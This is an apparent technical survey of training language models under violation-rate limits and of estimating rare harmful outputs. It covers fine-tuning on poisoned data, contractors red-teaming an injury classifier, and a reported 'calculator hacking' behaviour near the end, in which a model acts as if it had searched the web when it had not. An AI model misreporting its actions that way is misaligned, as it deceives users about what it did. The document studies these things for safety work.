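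PPO and GRPO already estimate gradients of this kind, so a developer can use them with a reward of $-v$. Subtracting a baseline from $v$ leaves the average gradient unchanged and lets training learn from safe responses too, by raising their probability. The violation rate changes smoothly because responses are sampled. If a product always returns the most likely response, the rate can jump when a different response becomes the most likely. Rare violations are also a problem because most batches contain none.

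### When the examples are fixed

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce stored answers and doesn't write its own. Entesari and Fazlyab, for example, limit the number of stored safe answers whose log-probability has dropped by more than 0.1. If one answer's log-probability has dropped by 0.3, a training step that reduces the drop to 0.29 is an improvement, but it doesn't change the count. The gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no direction for gradient descent to follow.

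Researchers faced this problem earlier with classifiers. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "rate constraint" for limits such as requiring a classifier to label at least 80% of examples positive. Researchers usually replace the count with a smooth function, called a surrogate. Let $z$ be the drop minus the tolerated drop $\tau$. Three common surrogates are the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-kz})$, the ramp $\max(1+kz,0)$ and the exponential $e^{kz}$, where $k$ sets the sharpness. The table gives their values for $\tau = 0.1$ and $k = 10$.

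| Drop in log-probability | True count | Sigmoid | Ramp | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 3 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 10 | 8,103 |

Cotter and colleagues warn that training on a surrogate can make the limit too strict or fail to meet it, and both can happen with the sigmoid. If no answer has changed, the true violation rate is zero but the sigmoid's average is 27%, far above a 5% limit. If 8% of answers drop by 0.11 and the sigmoid is close to zero for the rest, its average is about 4%, so the model passes the 5% limit even though its true violation rate is 8%. The sigmoid is also almost flat for the worst answers, so training barely corrects them.

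The ramp and the exponential never fall below the true count, so a model that keeps either one within a limit also keeps the true count within it on the same examples. But one badly degraded answer can count as several violations with the ramp, or thousands with the exponential.

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) shows that only half of the training procedure needs a surrogate. Its proxy method uses the surrogate to update the model, because that step requires a gradient. It updates the Lagrange multiplier with the true violation rate, since that step needs only the rate's value, which can be found by counting. The multiplier therefore falls once the true rate is below the limit, even if the surrogate overstates the number of violations.

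This method has theoretical drawbacks. The model and the multiplier no longer optimise the same function, and the guarantee covers a random mixture of models instead of a single one. Cotter and colleagues prove that the mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints. With one limit on violations, a developer might have to keep two language models and pick one at random for each request. The proof also assumes a solver that finds nearly optimal parameters, but in practice they use ordinary gradient descent.

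*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) extends the proxy method by measuring the true rate on a separate validation set, so the multiplier rises when the model breaks the limit on examples it hasn't trained on.

### Rate limits in GRPO

Girgis and colleagues add rate limits to GRPO, so their method belongs to the case where the model writes its own responses. Each response in a group gets a reward and a yes-or-no cost for each constraint. Training applies GRPO's usual standardisation to the reward and to each cost separately, then combines them into one score per response:

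$$A_i = \lambda_R Z_{R,i} - \sum_j \lambda_j Z_{j,i}$$

Here $Z_{R,i}$ is the standardised reward of response $i$, and $Z_{j,i}$ is its standardised cost for constraint $j$. Training also adjusts each constraint's weight $\lambda_j$ by comparing its raw violation rate with the target rate. The weights, including the reward's weight $\lambda_R$, always sum to 1, so a constraint that the model keeps violating can account for nearly all of the update without making the update larger.

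Standardising yes-or-no costs within a group gives each violation a larger cost when fewer responses break the rule. If one response in a group of eight breaks the rule, the mean cost is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so that response's standardised cost is $(1-0.125)/0.33$, or 2.65. If four responses break the rule, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each of the four has a standardised cost of only 1.

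| Violators in a group of eight | Standardised cost of each violator | Standardised cost of each safe response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

If none or all of the responses break the rule, the costs don't vary and the constraint contributes nothing.

Training can therefore fail to discourage a violation because violations are common in the group. Suppose the reward is weighted 0.6 and the constraint 0.4, and a violating response has a standardised reward of 1.5. If it is the only violator in the group, its score is $0.9 - 1.06 = -0.16$, and training makes it less likely. If it is one of four violators, its score is $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, and training makes it more likely. In the second case, the constraint's weight has to rise before training discourages violations on the prompt.

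The update therefore no longer follows the exact gradient of $V$. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies a prompt's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of a violation. That factor is about 10 when $p$ is 1% and 2 when $p$ is 50%, so training emphasizes prompts where violations are already rare. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update doesn't preserve the original objective exactly. As in the proxy method, the weight still responds to the real violation rate.

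### Why standardise the costs separately?

The more obvious design combines reward and costs first and standardises the total. Girgis and colleagues show that this gives each standardised cost an effective weight of

$$\tilde\lambda_j = \lambda_j\,\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the cost within the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the combined score. The influence of a constraint then depends on how much everything else varies.

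Suppose reward has a weight of 0.9, the constraint has a weight of 0.1, and one response in a group of eight violates the constraint. If the group's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the constraint has about 4% as much influence as the reward. If their standard deviation is 0.01, the constraint has nearly four times as much influence as the reward. Standardising the reward and the constraint separately makes the constraint's influence one-ninth of the reward's in both cases.

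The combined design is still defensible, because within one group, dividing the combined score by a single number changes the size of the update but not its direction. Training therefore still trades reward against violations at the stated rate. Separate standardisation drops that rate and treats one standard deviation of violations as comparable to one standard deviation of reward, so it has to be justified by better results.

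In a small simulated world, an agent had to reach a goal while keeping lava steps and low battery each to at most 1% of the time. With separate standardisation, both violation rates settled near their limits and the agent learned more reliably across five runs. With the combined design, both rates fell almost to zero early and stayed there, even though the learned weights were small. That agent met its limits but did worse at reaching the goal. When the weights were fixed, the combined design pushed lava visits almost to their minimum at a lava weight of only 0.01, so a designer had little control over the trade-off.

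### Short answers and correct answers

Girgis and colleagues tested the method on language models using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The reward was for brevity, and an answer violated a constraint if it was incorrect, in the wrong format or not a valid whole number. They chose a separate limit on violations for each of three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, because a limit that a small model can't meet would stall training.

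The table compares their method with three others. The combined design differs from theirs only in how it standardises. GDPO standardises separately but has no target rates. PPO-Lagrangian has target rates and adjustable weights but needs a second network to estimate how well a response is going.

| Model size | Wrong answers allowed | Separate standardisation | Combined design | GDPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
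|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 28.8% | 36.0% | 37.1% | 39.6% |
| 3 billion | 10% | 19.8% | 24.9% | 23.0% | 35.8% |
| 7 billion | 5% | 11.3% | 26.9% | 23.2% | 10.9% |

Separate standardisation clearly beat the combined design at every size. With the largest model, the combined design and GDPO both cut the average answer to fewer than 130 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and got about a quarter of the problems wrong. Separate standardisation averaged 257 tokens and made fewer than half as many errors. Comparing against GDPO is close to the best way to isolate the value of a target rate, but Girgis and colleagues report only one GDPO model at each size, and a different weighting might have given a better balance between length and accuracy.

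None of the models in the table met its limit on wrong answers. Girgis and colleagues report that training met the limits on the training problems and describe the difference on the test problems as a small shift. But the largest model reached only 88.7% accuracy against a required 95%, which means it made more than twice as many errors as the limit allowed. Adjusting the weights on a validation set, as in the extension of the proxy method, might have reduced this gap.

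### Staying on the road

The driving experiment comes closer to a safety rule. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to write out a car's path for the next four seconds. They rewarded it for progress, comfort and similar qualities, and set a 99% target for each of three rules: cause no collisions, stay on the drivable area, and drive in the correct direction.

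The tests used 450 difficult real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones, in which the car starts from a slightly wrong position or heading and has to recover. The overall score ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene where the car breaks a hard rule that the human driver kept.

| Training | On drivable area, real scenes | On drivable area, shifted scenes | Overall score, real | Overall score, shifted |
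|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 75.6% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Overall score as the reward | 80.0% | 75.9% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Fixed weights favouring the drivable area | 76.5% | 73.1% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Rate limits, combined design | 88.7% | 78.4% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Rate limits, separate standardisation | 92.8% | 83.0% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 89.1% | 81.2% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

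All three methods with target rates kept the car on the road more often than the fixed weights did. The fixed weights in the table gave 80% of the weight to the drivable area, but the model still left the road more often than before training. With equal weights, compliance on the real scenes fell to 66.1% while progress along the route increased. Girgis and colleagues tried only these two sets of weights, so the result has the same limitation as other comparisons with a coarse search.

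Using the overall score as the reward also worked poorly. A path that breaks one rule and a path that breaks three both score zero, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them.

With separate standardisation, the model kept to the drivable area in 92.8% of real scenes and 83.0% of shifted ones, and avoided causing collisions in 95.7% and 85.3%. The target for each was 99%, which allows violations in 1% of scenes. PPO-Lagrangian had a better overall score on the shifted scenes and fewer collisions on both sets, so the advantage of Constrained GRPO in this comparison is that it doesn't need the second network.

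### Why the weight overshoots

In the driving runs with separate standardisation, the learned drivable-area weight rose first, and compliance improved over roughly the first 1,000 steps. At around step 2,500, the model was meeting the drivable-area target but causing more collisions, and the learned collision weight rose sharply. With the combined design, the drivable-area weight climbed almost to its maximum while compliance stayed below 99%.

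These shifts are useful when they move the weight to the constraint that needs it, but they can also turn into cycles. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the cycles using control engineering. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier adds up every past excess, which engineers call integral control.

Suppose the limit is 1% and four successive checks find violation rates of 5%, 4%, 2% and 1%. The rates exceed the limit by 4, 3, 1 and 0 percentage points, so the running total is 4, 7, 8 and 8. The multiplier follows this total, so it is at its highest when the model first meets the limit. It keeps pushing the rate down, and drops back only after the rate has been below the limit for a while. By then the model may have become needlessly cautious, and violations return once the multiplier is low.

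Stooke and colleagues add two terms to damp these swings. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) uses the same kind of update, which in simplified form is

$$\lambda_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I\sum_{i\le t} e_i + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

where $e_t$ is the excess at check $t$ and the three $K$s are constants. The first term reacts to the current excess, and the last reacts to whether it is growing or shrinking. If all three constants are 1 and the first change counts as zero, the multiplier in the example is 8, 9, 7 and 7. It starts higher and begins to fall before the model reaches the limit. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, Stooke and colleagues found that this improved performance and made the results less sensitive to the settings.

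The running total can still grow too fast if the limit is strict and the starting model is very unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* replaces the total with a weighted average in which older excesses gradually count for less. This steadies the multiplier but can leave the violation rate slightly above the limit. Once the rate settles, the weighted average equals the current excess, so the multiplier can stay above zero only if some excess remains. For example, if holding the rate down takes a multiplier of 2, and $K_P$ and $K_I$ add up to 100, the rate settles 2 percentage points above the limit.

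Damping doesn't help when the model can't meet a limit. In Constrained GRPO, such a limit can also take up most of the shared weight and prevent the model from meeting the others. Girgis and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them during training.

An adjustable weight may still need a carefully chosen starting value. *SafeDojo* (2026), a robotics method based on Constrained GRPO, trains a model that controls a robot arm, using a separate model that predicts video of what each action would do. It limits a graded estimate of collision risk instead of a violation rate. In tests on one task, the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2, 48% with 0.3 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so the weight had little time to adjust from a poor starting value.

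A fixed weight of 0.3 gave 46% safe successes, compared with 48% for an adjustable weight that started at 0.3. But if collisions are ignored, the fixed weight completed the task more often, at 68% compared with 60%. At the chosen starting weight of 0.2, the average predicted risk was about half the limit, so the limit didn't determine the final trade-off. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting the limit on predicted risk doesn't establish that the robot meets the original safety requirement in use.

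### Limiting how many safe answers get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab work with fixed examples, so they need a surrogate. Their method is for a developer who fine-tunes a safety-trained model on a new task and wants to keep its safety training intact, even if some of the new data is harmful. The developer keeps a set of prompts with safe answers. Let $u_i$ be the drop in the log-probability of stored answer $i$ since the start of fine-tuning. The method limits the fraction of answers that drop by more than $\tau$:

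$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{u_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

Their cut-off of 0.1 means that an answer has become about 10% less likely, and their $\alpha$ is 5%. They replace the yes-or-no indicator with the ramp and require

$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(1 + k(u_i - \tau),\,0\big) - \alpha \le 0$$

With $k = 10$, an answer that drops by 0.3 scores $1 + 10 \times 0.2 = 3$. If it is one of 60 and the others haven't changed, the average is $3/60$, or 5%, which uses the whole budget. The true violation rate is only 1.7%, so the original limit would allow two more violations.

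With these settings, $k\tau = 1$, so the ramp simplifies to $10\max(u_i,0)$ and the cut-off disappears. The surrogate limit then requires the average positive drop to be at most 0.005. If every answer dropped by 0.006, the model would fail this test without a single violation. The method therefore starts from a limit on a count but trains on an average of positive magnitudes, much like RePO. By Markov's inequality, meeting the limit on this average guarantees the 5% limit on the same examples. In this form, the improvement comes from a stricter average in which better answers can't offset worse ones, although Entesari and Fazlyab present their approach as an alternative to controlling averages.

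### Correcting each step

Instead of a multiplier that accumulates past excesses, Entesari and Fazlyab calculate a new correction at every step. Let $L$ be the loss on the new task, so ordinary training moves in the direction $-\nabla L$. They look for the closest direction $q$ to this one that satisfies

$$\nabla g \cdot q \le -\kappa\,g$$

where $\kappa$ controls how quickly training may approach the limit. They set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate. The condition then has a simple meaning: if the surrogate changed in a straight line, it would be within its limit after the step. The solution is

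$$q = -\nabla L - \lambda^*\nabla g, \qquad \lambda^* = \max\left(0,\;\frac{\kappa g - \nabla g\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the task alone would move them by $(3, 1)$. Let $\nabla g = (0, 2)$, so only the second parameter affects the safety examples, and let $\kappa g = -0.5$, so the constraint has some slack. The condition then allows the second parameter to increase by at most 0.25. The formula gives $\lambda^* = (-0.5 + 2)/4 = 0.375$, and the corrected direction is $(3, 0.25)$. With no slack ($\kappa g = 0$), it would be $(3, 0)$. The model can still learn whatever doesn't conflict with the stored answers.

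The guarantee that training stays within the limit holds only for exact gradients and very small steps. In practice, each step uses 10 stored answers, for which a 5% budget allows a total ramp score of 0.5. A single answer that drops by 0.05 uses up this budget, and any true violation exceeds it. The AdamW optimiser used in the experiments also rescales each parameter's update, which can change the corrected direction. Each step takes about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

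Entesari and Fazlyab compared this correction with an ordinary adjustable multiplier on Qwen-3.5-4B. After training on maths, the harmful-response rate was 30.3% with the correction and 38.0% with the multiplier. After training on news classification, the rates were 32.4% and 34.6%. After training on sentiment classification, the correction did slightly worse, at 31.7% compared with 31.1%. The correction's largest advantage over the multiplier therefore came after the maths training, which left the model worse at maths than before under both methods.

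### Fine-tuning on poisoned data

In the main test, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each of three open models on 5,000 safe answers to produce an aligned reference. They then fine-tuned the reference on one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, or solving GSM8K problems. Half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. They compared their method with seven other defences and with no defence, using three training runs for each combination.

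The method usually kept the harmful-response rate close to that of the aligned reference. It had the lowest average rate on sentiment and news for both Qwen-3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are four of the nine combinations of model and task. Another defence had a lower rate on all three tasks for Qwen-3.5-9B and on maths for every model. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

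The trade-off is clearest in maths, because the models had more to learn. The table lists the harmful-response rate, then the share of maths problems solved. SafeLoRA modifies the model's weight changes after fine-tuning, and AsFT penalises changes that depart from the direction of the earlier safety training.

| Model | Original | Aligned reference | No defence | SafeLoRA | AsFT | Chance-constrained |
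|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% / 28.0% | 35.0% / 17.0% | 63.7% / 63.3% | 35.8% / 13.5% | 34.8% / 13.8% | 36.0% / 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% / 38.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 50.1% / 25.8% | 52.9% / 23.5% | 54.8% / 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 18.5% | 78.6% / 17.5% | 89.4% / 35.5% | 77.8% / 17.3% | 79.6% / 20.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the comparison should include only defences that keep harm near the reference level, and that among these, theirs lets the model learn the most maths. The table supports them. Models defended with SafeLoRA or AsFT were slightly safer in most cases but learned little or no maths.

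The result looks much weaker when compared with the original models. For Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the aligned reference was considerably more harmful than the original model, and Entesari and Fazlyab's method then preserved this worse behaviour. The original Qwen-3.5-9B gave fewer harmful responses than the defended model and solved more maths problems, so a developer would have done better to skip both stages of training. Entesari and Fazlyab cite earlier research in which training on ordinary instruction data weakened a model's safety, and training on the 5,000 safe answers may have had a similar effect.

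The defence still worked well when more of the data was harmful. For Qwen-3.5-4B on sentiment classification, raising the harmful share from 5% to 50% increased the harmful-response rate from 31.1% to 34.0%. Without a defence, it rose from 42.5% to 54.6%.

### Stored answers and new responses

The 5% limit applies to stored answers, while 34% to 79% of the models' own responses to harmful requests were harmful. The rate of harmful responses can rise without any change in the measure based on stored answers. For example, before fine-tuning, a model might respond to one prompt with the stored safe answer 1% of the time, other safe answers 89% of the time and harmful answers 10% of the time. After fine-tuning, the shares might be 1%, 9% and 90%. The method would record no degradation because the stored answer is as likely as before, even though the model has become nine times as likely to give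 a harmful answer.

Changing the stated rate $\alpha$ had little effect on how often the model responded harmfully in Entesari and Fazlyab's tests. When they varied it from 1% to 20% on Qwen-3.5-4B after sentiment training, the harmful-response rate stayed between 30.0% and 32.0%, with no steady trend. Lowering $k$ from 10 to 1 changed the requirement much more. An unchanged answer then scores 0.9 on the ramp, so the model can meet a 5% limit only by making the stored answers more likely than they were at the start. The harmful-response rate was still 30.3%, slightly below the 32.0% with $k = 10$, and accuracy was about the same. Entesari and Fazlyab see this stability as a strength because it makes the method easy to tune, but it also means that a developer can't choose $\alpha$ to get a particular rate of harmful responses.

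Entesari and Fazlyab also ran a harder test by starting from safer models. Antibody, another defence, had produced aligned versions of the three models with harmful-response rates of 20.4%, 22.4% and 42.6%. After poisoned fine-tuning with Entesari and Fazlyab's method, the rates rose to 34.7–37.8% for Qwen-3.5-4B, 34.1–44.4% for Qwen-3.5-9B and 54.3–64.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On maths, their method still had the lowest rates of any defence they tried. On the other two tasks, Antibody's own fine-tuning stage preserved more of the safety. They hadn't retuned $\tau$ for the safer models, but they also conclude that the likelihood of stored answers doesn't fully capture the extra safety.

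They suggest that future work apply the chance constraint to a reward model's scores of the model's own responses. The developer could turn those scores into yes-or-no verdicts and use the policy gradient, which needs no ramp. The limit would apply to what the model writes, as judged by the reward model.

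## How reliably can violations be detected and counted?

To limit how often a model's responses break a rule, a developer has to count violations. The count can be wrong because it covers too few responses to include a rare violation, or because the judge mislabels some responses.

### When violations are rare

At a violation rate of 0.1%, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain no violation, and Constrained GRPO learns nothing about the rule from them. A batch of 128 responses contains no violation 88% of the time, and a single violation puts the batch's measured rate at 0.78%. If the limit is 0.1%, the multiplier falls slightly after most batches and jumps after the others. These changes roughly balance over many batches, but estimating the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about 100,000 responses.

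Rare violations are also difficult to rule out by testing a finished model. If the violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent responses is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is roughly $3/n$. If a model produces no violations in 3,000 responses, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that its violation rate is below about 0.1%.

A model that meets the limit can also fail this test. If its true rate is 0.05%, it will produce 3,000 responses without a violation only 22% of the time. With 30,000 responses, the developer could allow up to 20 violations and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The same model would pass that test about 92% of the time.

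Even a very low violation rate matters once a model has many users. A rate of one in 100,000 gives about ten violations in a million responses, but a test of 3,000 responses would contain none 97% of the time.

### A pessimistic limit and a held-out test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* builds a statistical test into the training procedure. Its method, HC-RLHF, limits average cost, as Safe RLHF does, but allows for the uncertainty in estimating that average:

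1. The developer sets aside some prompts for a final test and trains on the rest.
2. During training, a Lagrange multiplier enforces a pessimistic limit, $\bar c + K s \le \tau$. Here $\bar c$ is the average cost, $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs, $\tau$ is the real limit, and $K$ is a safety margin that shrinks as the amount of data grows.
3. The trained model answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores its $m$ answers.
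4. The procedure calculates an upper bound on the true average cost and returns the model only if the bound is at or below $\tau$. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

The upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error and $t$ is a value from a standard statistical table. Suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10, the limit is zero and $\delta$ is 10%. With 4,000 test answers, the bound is −0.3, so the model passes. With 100 answers, it is about 0.8, so the model fails.

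The training margin is much larger than the test's. Training checks the model against the same prompts many times, so a model could appear to meet the limit by luck. The researchers therefore set

$$K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, and they chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With batches of 128, 4,000 test answers and a standard deviation of 10, the average cost during training would have to be about −5 to meet a limit of zero.

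The researchers ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with $\delta$ at 10%, and it never returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which narrowly supports the 10% guarantee. However, every model passed the final test, so the trials provide no evidence about whether the test can detect an unsafe model.

In another experiment, Llama3.2-3B was trained once with each method at five limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's margin could explain this, because it works like the offset in Safe RLHF. A fairer baseline would be Safe RLHF with an equally large offset, followed by the same test. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answers more harmless in 46% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in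 29%, and it rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55% and Safe RLHF's in 30%.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that the procedure has at most a $\delta$ chance of returning a model whose true average cost is above the limit. Because "No Solution Found" counts as a safe outcome, a $\delta$ of 10% doesn't guarantee that 90% of the returned models are safe. If 100 runs returned only five models, all five could be unsafe. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a developer tested ten unsafe models and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 65% of the time.

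The guarantee applies to average cost, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones, as they can in Safe RLHF. With 4,000 test answers and a limit of zero, a model would pass even if 40% of its answers were violations with a cost of +10 and the other 60% had a cost of −10.

The costs also come from a learned model. HC-RLHF trains this model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues needed to fix the zero point. A guaranteed average cost below zero may therefore indicate little about actual harm. The guarantee also requires prompts in use to come from the same distribution as those in the test, which the paper acknowledges may not hold.

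A developer could keep this procedure and test the violation rate instead, but the t-test is unsuitable for rare yes-or-no events. If a test finds no violations, the standard deviation is zero and so is the upper bound on the violation rate, which wrongly implies that violations are impossible. The researchers suggest Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It is valid for yes-or-no events, but zero violations in 3,000 responses would give an upper bound of about 2.2%, compared with 0.1% from the exact binomial calculation.

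### Searching for rare failures

Developers can search for inputs that cause a rare failure instead of waiting for one to turn up in a random sample. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their system was supposed to continue short stories without injuring any characters. A language model wrote the continuations, and a classifier rejected those it classified as describing an injury.

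Contractors attacked the classifier by writing passages that described injuries but that it scored as safe. The researchers used GPT-3 to paraphrase these passages, then gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. They retrained the classifier after each kind of attack, adding 18,910 examples in total. This raised the average time contractors needed to find a new failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

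A random test would have shown no improvement. On ordinary story continuations, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious ones. Both did well because Ziegler and colleagues used very strict cut-offs. The final classifier rejected anything with an injury score above 0.18%, including about a quarter of the harmless continuations. On these figures, filtering cut the injurious share from 2.4% to about 0.003%. The generator could produce another continuation after each rejection, and contractors judged the filtered continuations about as good as unfiltered ones.

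The attack times show how hard failures are to find, but not how likely they are in ordinary use. A targeted search can find a failure that no user will encounter, or miss one that many users will.

### Estimating probabilities too small to count

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to directly estimate how often a particular word or symbol would be a model's top choice to come next. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight formally defined distributions of random prompts. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion prompts, and selected outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model runs, so ordinary sampling would usually never produce the chosen output.

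They tested two methods based on importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{event}\}\right]$$

If a prompt is 1,000 times as likely under $q$ as under the original distribution $p$, a failure on that prompt counts as one thousandth of a failure.

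The other two methods extrapolate from the network's internal activity or output scores. One splits the activity for each prompt into two uncorrelated parts, then combines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. With $n$ prompts, this gives $n^2$ artificial cases to check for the rare output. Importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

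Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because it can estimate the probability of a failure without an example of one. They propose training a model to minimise the estimated probability of bad behaviour, which would allow a violation rate to serve as a training objective even when it is too small to measure by counting. With importance sampling, this is largely adversarial training, because the estimate depends on finding inputs that make the model fail. Training with extrapolation might reduce failures that nobody has found, but Wu and Hilton tested extrapolation only on small models and single-word outputs.

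These estimates are also hard to score. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton used the loss $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. The loss is undefined when the estimate is zero, so they adjusted the estimates using known true probabilities. A developer wouldn't have those probabilities, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) criticises the measure for this reason.

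### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

Larger models can fail on a prompt in only a tiny fraction of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these small probabilities to predict failures across many more prompts than they had tested. For the main experiments, the Anthropic-led team generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances.

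One method estimates the probability $p$ that each query produces a particular harmful output and converts it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. It then fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries. Extending the line gives a highest probability of about one in 15,000 among 10,000 queries and one in 3,000 among 100,000.

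Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling many responses. In a smaller test, they sampled responses and checked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. They assumed that future queries would resemble the tested ones, and their forecasts depend heavily on the ten highest scores.

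In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a query produces a harmful response, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled responses from that version, and used importance sampling to correct for the change. If a harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a hundred under the unsafe version, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a violation. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

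Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

These larger figures are very sensitive to judge error. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would make 63% of queries with only safe responses appear to have a harmful one. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge erred less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors can affect their estimates.

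Small changes in wording can also greatly change the risk of a violation. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. An estimate for one query is therefore weak evidence about its paraphrases. However, after estimating probabilities for 30% of their reworded queries, Angell and colleagues could predict the highest risks among the other 70% well.

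*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare probabilities without access to a model's weights. The method moves through a series of increasingly severe events and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. If 10% of prompts pass the first level, 10% of those pass the next, and 20% of those reach the target, the overall probability is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 0.2%. The method can use as few as 200 model evaluations, but it requires a graded measure of severity, even if the target is a yes-or-no event. Eshra and colleagues tested it on overlong and repetitive responses, not harmful ones, and the probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts.

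In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response, and counted violations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

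Their forecasts of the rates themselves were generally within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They think the simulation differed too much from the real product. They also used the same AI graders for the forecasts and the later checks, so the comparison couldn't reveal errors the graders made in both.

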